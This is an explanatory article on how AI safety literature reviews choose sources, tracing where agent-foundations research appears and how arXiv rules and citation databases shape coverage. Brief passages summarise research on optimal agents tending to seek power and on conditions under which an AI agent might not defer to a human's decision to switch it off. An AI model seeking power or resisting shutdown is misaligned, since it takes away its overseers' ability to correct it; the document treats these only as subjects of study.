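# Peer-review-only rules in AI safety literature reviews and the research they leave out

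## What field reviews count as a source

Before surveying the existing research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, a reviewer has to decide which documents count as research. A strict reviewer admits only papers that independent referees have accepted for publication. A more permissive one also admits papers that no referee has seen yet, reports from companies and institutes, and posts on discussion sites. This matters because some AI safety researchers, especially theorists, publish mainly in the formats that a strict reviewer excludes.

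### One result in four formats

Alexander Turner's work on power-seeking is a convenient test case because it exists in several formats. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether an AI agent that pursues its goal as well as possible would tend to gather power, whatever the goal. They put the paper on arXiv, a public repository where researchers share papers before or without refereeing, and later revised it. The refereed version (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) has the same title and is in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Turner also explained the theory in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. A chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a longer work on arXiv, has the paper's title and nearly the same abstract.

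Turner's post uses a Markov decision process (the "MDP" in its title), which consists of states, actions, and rules for how each action moves the agent from state to state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that maximizes total reward, with later rewards discounted. In the post's example, the agent can either take candy and stay with it for good, or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent cares mostly about the distant future, each of the three endings is equally likely to be the best. Two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

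Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent can do from there on average across many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Subtracting removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't control. The candy state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw, and the waiting state has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the general theorem as follows: if one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power on most reward functions.

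Whether this theorem appears in a review, and in which form, depends on the rule:

| Format | Only peer-reviewed work | Preprints as well | Forum posts and reports as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LessWrong post | no | no | yes |
| arXiv paper (2019) | no | yes | yes |
| NeurIPS paper (2021) | yes | yes | yes |
| Chapter of the longer arXiv work (2022) | no | yes | yes |

Under the broadest inclusion rule, the reviewer has four documents that report roughly one result between them, and must merge them to avoid counting the same theory four times.

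Turner's post describes the sixth version of the arXiv paper, in which the theorems assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed across states. He added a note in July 2021 that the theorems no longer need this assumption. The post is easier to follow than the paper, but the theorems it describes are less general than those in later versions.

### The terms

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a submission to independent experts, who advise on whether to publish it. An archival publication, such as the NeurIPS paper, is a work in a journal, book or conference proceedings that has a permanent, citable record. A peer-review-only rule limits a literature review to works accepted for publication through peer review.

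A preprint is a paper posted publicly, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. A technical report is a research document released by the organisation that did the work, without outside refereeing. For instance, the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute hosts Thorstad's paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* on its website. The paper examines how much theorems like Turner's bear on the likelihood that AI will soon endanger humanity. If the institute's copy were the only version, a reviewer who accepted only peer-reviewed work would include Turner's theorem but leave out Thorstad's criticism of it.

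A forum post is research published on a discussion site, either on its own or as part of a series called a sequence. *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a well-known sequence. Forum posts, blog posts and technical reports make up the informal sources. Librarians use an older and broader term, grey literature, for anything released outside commercial and academic publishing.

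Arguments about the rule often concern two kinds of research, agent foundations and conceptual research. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on agency, decision-making, abstraction and self-modification, meant to support the alignment of very capable AI (alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend). The power-seeking theorem, for example, concerns what optimal agents do in general and can be checked without training a model. Conceptual research mainly produces definitions, distinctions, arguments or problem statements. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims would help an agent reach almost any final goal, and that a broad range of intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. He stated this idea in plain prose, without a theorem or experiment. Turner and his co-authors later set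 out to formalise it, and their mathematics depends on it.

### Who can post on the forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community site about human reasoning, and AI is now a major subject there. Newcomers can submit posts, but moderators assess each new user's first contribution and may reject it. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, written by the site's lead moderator, the standard is particularly high for newcomers who write about AI. The later *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from submitting any AI output. In a subsequent announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the site's team extended automatic rejection to approved users' posts that a detector scores above a threshold.

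The same team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018, and entry there is much harder. The forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the membership in 2021 at about 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and promote other people's work to the forum. Everyone else can submit a post and wait, perhaps for a few days, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes it. In the discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator wrote that the team rejects almost all membership applications and prefers to invite people itself.

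So a post on the Alignment Forum by a non-member has passed some selection by people who know the subject. The forum's founders come close to calling this peer review. In their FAQ, they argue that immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality", which they call "peer review" in quotation marks, now serve a young field better than journals do. But a forum post is still unrefereed under the usual definition, because readers vote after publication, members post without any check, and nobody is required to go through a proof line by line before it appears.

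### What kind of review it is

A peer-review-only rule can do more harm or good in some kinds of review than in others. In a narrative survey, the writer chooses works by judgement to explain a subject. Citing a forum post beside a journal article does little harm there, since no one will compute percentages from the reference list. A field map lists who is working on what, for people who want to join the work, fund it or avoid duplicating it. One annual map of technical AI safety, itself a LessWrong post, includes both papers and blog posts.

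A bibliometric count measures publications, authors or citations by year or topic, usually with data from a citation database, which is an index of publications and the references between them. If the data leave out a format, every share and trend line can shift. A missing format can also skew the results of a systematic review, in which reviewers answer a stated question using all the eligible works found in a documented search and describe their method in enough detail for another team to repeat it.

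### The steps of a systematic review

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) systematically reviewed what they call "primarily peer-reviewed" research, following the usual steps. They began by asking which risks across the life of an AI system safety research addresses and which remedies researchers propose.

They then searched two citation databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or author keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning together with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Further terms restricted the results to stages such as design, deployment and decommissioning. They also used snowballing, following the references from and citations to 11 influential papers, partly to catch important work that had not gone through peer review.

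A review's search can miss a paper that meets its eligibility rules. The refereed version of the power-seeking paper meets the peer-review requirement, and its abstract mentions reinforcement learning, which satisfies the AI part of that query. But neither the title nor the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings contains a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Unless a database record supplied such a keyword, the query would have missed the paper, and only snowballing could have found it.

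A review's sampling frame is the set of works its search could have found. A LessWrong post that isn't indexed in Web of Science or Scopus is outside the frame of a search in those databases, so screeners never see it. In practice, the choice of database already excludes much of the work that a peer-review-only rule would exclude.

After the search, reviewers remove duplicates. Software can fairly easily match two records with the same title, and a preprint and its conference version often share a title. Turner's post has a different title from his paper, so a person would have to notice the connection. At this point Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from snowballing.

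The two reviewers then screened the papers, first by title and abstract, then by full text. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms in their stated motivation, or were too tied to one application to offer general lessons. They kept 383, or about 14 per cent. The motivation criterion leaves room for judgement. The abstract of the power-seeking paper is largely about agents that seek power and doesn't explicitly mention building safe ones, so two careful screeners could easily disagree about whether it qualifies.

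Reviewers then code each remaining work, reading it and labelling its topic, method and other features. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh developed their labels as they read, merging them along the way, and they acknowledge that this introduces some annotator bias. In the last step, synthesis, reviewers group and count the coded works and draw conclusions. Any claim of the form "most AI safety research is about X" comes from this step and covers only the research that passed all the earlier ones.

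### The reasons for each rule

The usual argument for a peer-review-only rule is that it ensures a minimum level of quality. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that their focus on peer-reviewed work ensures "a standard of quality and rigor". A review team can hardly recheck every proof and experiment in hundreds of papers, but the rule means that at least someone outside the author's circle has looked at each paper.

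Reproducibility is another reason. A second team can run a published query on the same database with the same cut-off date (1 November 2023, in this case) and compare the results. Forum posts are less stable because authors keep editing them. Turner has added notes to his at least twice, in 2021 and 2023.

Including forum posts would also increase the screening workload. The Alignment Forum alone had about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments by the time of its 2021 FAQ. Screening only the posts would have added roughly three quarters to the number of database records that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened, and LessWrong would have added many more.

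People writing reviews also need to get them published, and journal referees may object to a review that gives a blog post the same weight as a refereed paper. Referees' approval has mattered more in computer science since 2025, when arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in that category unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reported that arXiv made the change because its volunteer moderators were struggling to handle the large number of such papers, many of them AI-generated.

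The main argument against a peer-review-only rule is that it limits coverage. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concede that their own rule "inherently excludes a significant portion of the AI safety landscape". They describe LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as central platforms for certain communities, and recommend that later reviewers include a wider range of sources.

Peer-review-only rules also delay when reviews can include new research. The power-seeking theory appeared on arXiv in December 2019 and in the NeurIPS proceedings in 2021. A reviewer searching in 2020 would have missed it under a peer-review-only rule, but would have found an early form of it if preprints were allowed.

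Advocates of a wider rule also hope to reduce publication bias, the tendency of journals and conferences to favour striking positive results over failures and null findings. A researcher whose approach failed may write a post about it but see no point in preparing a paper. Posts can also record a researcher's later doubts about published work. In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of his LessWrong post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives a badly unrealistic picture of the role reward functions play in training. The paper's abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings has no such warning.

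## Where agent-foundations and conceptual research is published

Turner's power-seeking theorem eventually appeared in refereed conference proceedings, so a literature review limited to peer-reviewed work could include it. Other alignment theory was never published in a refereed venue, or only parts of it were. The cases below are well-known examples from agent foundations and closely related philosophy. They aren't a random sample, so they show what can happen to such work but not how often it happens.

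### Six publication histories

Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors posted *Logical Induction* on arXiv in September 2016. The paper presents a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It describes a market in which a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, so the share's price works as a probability. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that computes its trades reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can exploit them. The paper gives an algorithm that produces such prices and proves that they converge over time to values that satisfy the laws of probability.

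The arXiv version of *Logical Induction* is over a hundred pages long, far too long for most conferences. A condensed version passed peer review and appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. Its title is *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, so a title search for "logical induction" won't find it. Most of the proofs are only in the arXiv version, which was not peer-reviewed.

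Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares posted *Functional Decision Theory* on arXiv in October 2017. They argue that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the function that its reasoning computes, including wherever a predictor computes the same function. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the second box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the agent can't change what is already inside. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because agents who reason that way find the million dollars.

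Soares had already defended functional decision theory with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in March 2017 and the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020. In the puzzle behind the title, a man learns that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will come for him in that city. If he intends to stay in Damascus, he should expect Death there, so causal decision theory favours leaving. Once he intends to leave, it favours staying. Under functional decision theory, he accepts that a perfect prediction will match whatever he decides, so he stays and saves the cost of the journey.

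A philosophy journal rejected the main paper on the theory, according to a December 2018 blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed it. Schwarz had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because the authors had already revised it once and serious problems remained. He granted that it made a significant point but criticised its clarity, its treatment of the existing literature and its arguments. The paper seems to exist only as a preprint, so a review with a peer-review-only rule would include a defence of the theory but omit its fullest statement. The review would also omit Schwarz's criticism and the one that the philosopher William MacAskill posted on LessWrong in 2019.

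*Embedded Agency*, the sequence by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, mainly states problems. In most formal models of decision-making, the agent is outside its environment, as a person playing a video game is outside the game. A real agent is part of the world it has to reason about, smaller than that world, and made of parts it could alter or damage. Demski and Garrabrant ask how such an agent should make decisions and how it can model a world bigger than itself, build successors it can trust, and keep its own parts from working against it. They published the sequence on the forums in October and November 2018 and put a version on arXiv in February 2019. No refereed version seems to exist.

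Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to solve one of these problems. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over a set of hypotheses, and the usual guarantees assume that one of them is exactly right. An agent smaller than its environment can't hold a complete description of it, so this assumption fails. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who posts as Diffractor let a hypothesis be a whole set of probability distributions, which can fix some features of the world and leave the rest open. In simplified form, the agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected utility under the worst distribution $p$ in the set $C$:

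$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}[U]$$

The infra-Bayesianism sequence began to appear on the Alignment Forum in August 2020. Some of its ideas later appeared in ordinary learning theory papers. Kosoy posted *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* on arXiv in 2024, and she and Alexander Appel wrote a 2025 follow-up, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which was apparently accepted by COLT, a refereed conference on learning theory. Neither title contains the word "infra-Bayesian".

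John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents concerns which hidden variables different minds would both find useful. Suppose someone flips a biased coin ten thousand times and splits the results into two equal batches, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Once the bias $\Lambda$ is known, neither batch gives any further information about the other. Either batch alone also reveals the bias almost as well as both together. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions, at least approximately:

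$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

$$P(\Lambda\mid X_1,X_2)\approx P(\Lambda\mid X_1)\approx P(\Lambda\mid X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell posted *Natural Latents: The Math* in December 2023. In their September 2025 arXiv paper, they prove conditions under which two agents that make the same predictions can translate between their hidden variables. No refereed version seems to have followed.

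Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* took the most conventional route. He responds to the off-switch game, a model from a refereed 2017 conference paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the game, a robot can take an action of uncertain value $U$, switch itself off for a value of 0, or let a human decide. If the human knows $U$ and chooses well, letting the human decide is never worse for the robot:

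$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

For instance, if the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, acting and switching off are both worth 0 on average, while deferring is worth 5. Neth gives two reasons why an AI agent might still not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer. The paper appeared in 2025 on arXiv and in the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

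| Work | First public version | Refereed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Logical Induction* | arXiv, 2016 | Condensed and retitled, TARK, 2017 |
| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | MIRI, 2017 | *Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 |
| *Functional Decision Theory* | arXiv, 2017 | None known; rejected by one journal |
| *Embedded Agency* | Forum sequence, 2018 | None known |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Forum sequence, 2020 | Apparently one later paper, COLT, 2025 |
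| Natural latents | Forum post, 2023 | None known |
| *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* | arXiv, 2025 | *Philosophical Studies*, 2025 |

The papers that passed peer review all addressed a problem that some academic community already studied. Philosophers had argued about Death in Damascus for decades, and learning theorists have a large literature on bandits (problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs). Embedded agency and natural latents had no such community. There are too few cases to establish that an existing community helps a paper pass review, but the hypothesis fits the reasons researchers give for staying on the forum.

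### Forum posts and preprints in 2022

For numbers on the wider field, the most detailed early source is Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They wanted to help newcomers, who had trouble finding their way around a literature scattered over many media. They collected whatever they could find and counted it by source:

| Source | Items |
| --- | --- |
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
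| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers on alignment | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries of other work | 420 |
| Reports and papers not on arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

The team collected about three forum posts for every arXiv paper. That ratio is easy to overinterpret, because a forum post can be a few paragraphs long and a paper can be a hundred pages, yet each counts as one item. The team downloaded every Alignment Forum post as of 21 March 2022, apart from event announcements, so the forum count was close to complete. The arXiv count depended on what a few people had noticed, because the team started with a bibliography from 2020 and added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading.

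Kirchner and colleagues noticed that their collection was missing papers, because its arXiv numbers fell sharply after 2019 while the forum kept growing. To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that those papers cited. It ranked a random alignment paper above a random cited paper about 75% of the time. They ran it on arXiv's artificial-intelligence section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above a cut-off.

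With the other 4,621 papers included, arXiv has up to about 5,300 items, more than twice the forum's 2,100 posts. That total probably includes many papers that an alignment researcher wouldn't recognise as alignment work, since the classifier was only moderately accurate and most of what it sorted was ordinary AI research. Depending on what counts as alignment, the true ratio of posts to papers in 2022 could lie anywhere between 2,100 to 700 and 2,100 to 5,300. Comparisons that cite the 700 papers should therefore mention the 4,621 as well.

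The analysis of topics is more useful here. The team used a language model to turn each forum post's or arXiv paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers. Then they had an algorithm sort the texts into five clusters. They named the clusters after looking at who wrote most in each, and checked the names against the most frequent words:

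- agent alignment, mostly about systems trained by reinforcement learning to act in an environment
- alignment foundations, which seeks formal and conceptual foundations for the field
- tool alignment, mostly about language models and similar systems
- AI governance
- value alignment, about working out human preferences and respecting them

Work in the foundations, governance and value clusters tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, while work in the agent and tool clusters tended to appear on arXiv. The team summarise this as a split between theory and applied work.

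The method could explain part of that pattern. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the team used their first two to five paragraphs instead, and a difference in writing style may have helped separate posts from papers. This part of the analysis also left out reports, which may make governance look more forum-based than it was. But the finding for foundations agrees with the publication histories above, in which embedded agency, infra-Bayesianism and natural latents first appeared on the forum.

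Foundations was also the largest cluster, with 988 items. Stuart Armstrong had 154 of them, Garrabrant 95, Demski 94, Wentworth 57 and Diffractor 44. Together these five wrote up to 45 per cent of the cluster, or somewhat less if the total counts co-written posts twice. A review that leaves out the forum can lose most of their work, and with it much of the subfield.

The team's 707 papers are preprints, and the team didn't report how many had passed peer review. A reviewer therefore can't work out from the study how much alignment theory a peer-review-only rule would have excluded in 2022, but can infer that the rule would probably have excluded a larger share of theory than of experiments.

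### Why authors don't submit

One reason this research appears in forum posts is that many of the ideas aren't finished. A theorist may have a promising definition but no theorem, or a problem but no solution, and a post is a normal way to ask for help. Even a review that includes forum posts can miss such work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the annual map of the field, says that it tries to cover early-stage work but mostly captures problems that someone could already write a paper about.

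Refereeing also takes time. Levinstein and Soares published their paper in a journal about three years after releasing the draft. Yudkowsky and Soares revised their paper, and it was still rejected. Kirchner and colleagues describe a field that chose its publishing venues for speed, and researchers who expect AI to advance quickly have reason to avoid a three-year wait.

Many of the people a theorist most wants to reach already read the forum. Career incentives probably matter too. University researchers need refereed papers to get jobs and promotions, while researchers who work at nonprofit institutes or live on grants need to convince funders, who may be happy to read a blog post.

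The hardest obstacle to remove is the lack of a fitting venue. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his field as "not really math, not really science". In the usual picture, scientists look for theories that explain observations and then test their predictions, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and the theorems needn't describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agents, which are real, but he works almost entirely with mathematics. He adds that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

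People sometimes ask Altair what experiments he plans, and he finds the question hard to connect to his work. The powerful agents that concern him don't exist yet, and he thinks they would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. In his view, existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to study. He also thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but don't understand it. He models his work on computability theory, which Alan Turing founded in a 1936 paper. Altair says Turing wanted to understand computation well enough to build better computers, and doubts that the paper required experiments.

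Altair's description implies difficulties with journal review, although he isn't writing about journals. A machine-learning referee will probably ask for experiments. A mathematician may find the theorems correct but too easy, or not see why they matter, because the hard part was choosing the definitions. In a dialogue on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alex_Altair and Elizabeth discuss what it would mean for agent foundations to have a paradigm. One candidate is a set of methods that people generally agree are successful at solving problems. Without such agreement, two competent referees could judge the same paper by different standards.

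One critic, who describes himself as an outsider, replied to Altair's post by arguing that experiments are how researchers learn whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything real. Most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, he says, and people remember the exceptions because they make good stories. He also points out that humans and AI models are agents researchers can already study, and that anyone can query the models cheaply. If a theory of agency applies to neither, he sees no reason to trust it about future systems. He adds that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise.

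Another commenter replied that thought and mathematics have produced many basic scientific concepts, including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's analysis of simultaneity. The commenter accepted that there is a selection effect but said that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic answered that those theories succeeded only because scientists later checked them against experiments.

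The critic seems right that a theory of agency should have something to say about humans and current models. A referee could reasonably ask for that, and an author could often answer without running an experiment, for example by showing which human behaviour fits the definition and which doesn't. The other commenter's examples still count against requiring every paper to contain its own experiment, since information theory would have failed that requirement. So some rejections would reflect a bad fit between field and venue, and others real gaps in the work. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to a paper that was never submitted.

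### The case for submitting anyway

Altair hopes that agent foundations might someday have as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology had. That hope supports one of the better arguments for submission, although he doesn't make it. Most of the mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists who could join the field read journals and conference proceedings rather than the Alignment Forum, and they need to publish in those venues too. Jan Brauner made a related argument in a 2022 LessWrong post, *Your posts should be on arXiv*, urging alignment researchers to put suitable posts where other academics would find them.

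Referees from outside the field would also force authors to write more clearly. The critic of Altair's post says almost every LessWrong post explaining agent foundations has left him unsatisfied, although different authors have tried different styles. Readers who already share the background assumptions won't notice when a post fails to state them. Schwarz, a specialist in decision theory who didn't share them, read Yudkowsky and Soares's paper carefully. His review didn't lead to publication, but he told them which parts philosophers would find unclear or unsupported.

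Authors can keep posting on the forum while submitting work for peer review. Turner and his co-authors had a public preprint well before the conference version, and Levinstein and Soares had a public draft. Authors can also submit only the part of their work that fits the venue. Garrabrant and his co-authors condensed a very long paper for TARK, and Kosoy turned ideas from a forum sequence into work on bandits for learning theorists. The new journals and refereed proceedings for alignment theory should make submission easier.

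Authors may bend their research to suit referees. Altair says that any experiment he ran would be like ticking a box on a bureaucratic form, and a paper with a token experiment is no better than the same paper without one. A forum post is probably still the right format for a rough sketch of an open problem. The case for submitting to peer review is much stronger once the author has a theorem, or an argument that engages with an existing literature, because most of the work is done by then and refereeing mainly takes writing time and patience.

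### What arXiv accepts now

Authors can post a preprint on arXiv without waiting for referees. This has become harder for conceptual work in computer science because arXiv requires peer review for review articles and position papers, a rule it announced on 31 October 2025 in *Attention Authors* (2025). A position paper argues for a view, as much conceptual alignment research does.

arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of existing rules. It had never listed such papers among the types it normally accepts, but moderators had let some in at their discretion, usually those of academic interest by known researchers. According to 404 Media, arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". Authors must now document that such a paper has passed peer review, or arXiv will probably reject it. Ordinary research papers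 in computer science don't need this documentation. Other categories can adopt the same practice if they see a similar rise in submissions.

Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested arXiv's reasoning for the change, which arXiv had not supported with published numbers. Two detection methods showed more AI-generated text in recent years in both review and non-review papers, with a higher proportion among reviews. But because arXiv gets far more non-review papers, the estimated number of AI-generated papers was almost six times higher among non-reviews. The rule therefore doesn't address most AI-generated papers. It also affects some subjects much more than others. The Computers and Society section, which includes some alignment work such as the survey by Kirchner and colleagues, could lose half its papers.

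Several other rules make arXiv a poor substitute for a forum. According to its *Policies for specific content types*, articles should be complete final drafts, and arXiv typically doesn't accept opinion pieces, proposals for future research or very short work. It accepts short comments on other papers, but, with rare exceptions, only if the original is also on arXiv. So someone who wants to criticize a forum post on arXiv generally has to write a full paper.

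arXiv tightened its rules further in 2026:

- Since 21 January, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. Before that, an email address from a university or similar institution was enough. Independent researchers usually had no such address, so the change probably affects new academics more than them.
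- In May, a member of the moderation team announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI text in a paper. Maruccia (2026) reported that banned authors must then publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can return.
- Since 1 October, each author has been limited to two new submissions per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the new limit a stopgap. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and Boboris attributes the growth partly to AI tools.

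*Embedded Agency* appeared on the forum in parts over a few weeks. The monthly limit rules out posting a sequence that way as separate preprints, though it doesn't affect a theorist who writes a few long papers a year.

The 2025 change would affect the works discussed above differently. *Logical Induction* and the paper on natural latents contain new theorems, so they should count as ordinary research, and a journal has accepted Neth's paper. *Embedded Agency* is the doubtful case, because a moderator could plausibly call it a position paper or a proposal for future research. If so, arXiv would reject it today unless a journal or conference had accepted it first. An author could try another arXiv category, but moderators can move a submission to the category they think fits. Some universities offer an alternative, such as the Stanford Digital Repository, which invites Stanford authors to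 deposit their review and position papers and get a permanent identifier. An independent researcher has no university repository and will probably just use the forum.

Until late 2025, a reviewer who accepted arXiv papers could expect some unrefereed position papers among them. Since then, position papers in the computer-science category have mostly had to pass peer review before being posted, so a rule that admits preprints now adds much less of this kind of work. Yearly counts of conceptual preprints could also drop after October 2025 even if researchers were writing as much as before.

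## How citation databases and citation trails limit what a review can find

Where a theorist publishes also affects whether a reviewer can find the work, because database searches and most snowballing depend on a database having a record of it.

### How a work gets into each database

Web of Science selects whole publications, not single papers. Editors at Clarivate, which owns it, judge each journal against 28 criteria, 24 on editorial quality and 4 on influence, according to Clarivate's *Editorial selection process*. Only publishers can submit a journal, so an author whose paper is missing can't apply to have it added.

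Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the rules for conference proceedings are stricter in some ways. Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection* lists 26 criteria, and a volume must meet all of them. Clarivate evaluates each volume independently, so the database can include one year's proceedings but not the next year's. A publisher must also have a partnership with Clarivate, which says it can't consider all proceedings.

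Web of Science keeps preprints in a separate collection, the Preprint Citation Index. Clarivate launched it in 2023 with nearly two million preprints from arXiv and four other repositories, and leaves them out of its citation metrics. The collection includes arXiv's computer-science papers, according to Clarivate's *Preprint Citation Index*. A reviewer who reports searching "Web of Science" may not have searched this collection, so the review should name the collections searched.

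Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, also selects entire journals and proceedings to index. It has around 90 million works, according to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. In 2021, Scopus began adding arXiv preprints to author profile pages, but not to its main document search.

Google Scholar uses software, rather than editors choosing journals, to crawl websites for pages that look like scholarly articles. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles, which can include preprints and technical reports, and to show at least the full abstract without a login. The guidelines don't mention forums. LessWrong posts are free to read and have titles, authors and dates, but the site probably doesn't qualify because it also hosts comments, event notices and essays on many subjects.

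An author can get around this by saving a post as a PDF, with a title, authors and a bibliography, and linking to it from a personal publications page. Google Scholar should normally find the file within several weeks. It also lists some works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a few often-cited posts may appear there without their text.

OpenAlex is a free database that combines other organisations' records. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, its sources include arXiv, thousands of institutional repositories, and Crossref and DataCite, which register DOIs (permanent identifiers for documents). OpenAlex is far larger than Scopus, with over 320 million works according to its *Works Overview*.

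OpenAlex merges a preprint with its published version if they share an identifier or if their titles and authors match closely enough. A change of title can prevent the merge. *Logical Induction* and its condensed conference version have entirely different titles, so OpenAlex could easily list them as two works.

OpenAlex used to take most of its data from publishers and treat repository records as secondary. Its *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* explains that it now creates works directly from repository records, so a technical report that an institute deposits in a repository has a better chance of getting its own record.

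A LessWrong post normally has no DOI and isn't in a repository, so OpenAlex has nothing to import. The obstacle is administrative, since blog posts can get DOIs. Rogue Scholar, an archive for science blogs, had given them to 50,000 posts from 192 blogs by June 2026, and Crossref uses it for its own blog, as it describes in *scholarly blogs and their place in the research nexus*. The Alignment Forum could presumably make a similar arrangement.

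Semantic Scholar, run by the Allen Institute for AI, gets its records from publishers, repositories and web crawling. It includes arXiv papers and most machine-learning proceedings, though its records of the proceedings are untidy.

| Database | arXiv preprints | Machine-learning proceedings | Forum posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web of Science | In a separate index | Volumes that pass selection | No |
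| Scopus | On author profiles | Incomplete | No |
| Google Scholar | Yes | Yes | Mostly no; some bare entries |
| OpenAlex | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Not without a DOI or repository copy |
| Semantic Scholar | Yes | Mostly | Not normally |

Neth's article in *Philosophical Studies* should be in all five databases. *Functional Decision Theory* exists only as a preprint, so an ordinary search of Scopus or the main Web of Science collection would miss it, but the other three should have it. Searches can find *Embedded Agency* because its authors also put a version on arXiv. The original infra-Bayesianism sequence has no arXiv version, so a search would find at best a bare entry for it.

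### Measured gaps in coverage

*Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) examined 16.8 million recent publications that all three databases contained, and found similar numbers of references per publication in each. This result is useful for deciding which database to trust for reference lists, but because the sample included only shared publications, it can't show whether Scopus lacks papers that OpenAlex has.

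*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) looked in Google Scholar and Scopus for 2,088 papers from computer systems conferences. Google Scholar had all of them, but Scopus was missing 123, or about 6 per cent.

The gap seems to be larger for machine learning. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) reports that Scopus and two computing libraries indexed "only a fraction" of the relevant papers from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, the three leading conferences, but doesn't give a percentage. To find the missing papers, the reviewers used Google Scholar to search the websites that host the proceedings, and took the 200 most relevant results from each. This method can also miss papers, because a site-restricted search in Google Scholar covers only the copy of each paper that Google Scholar treats as primary.

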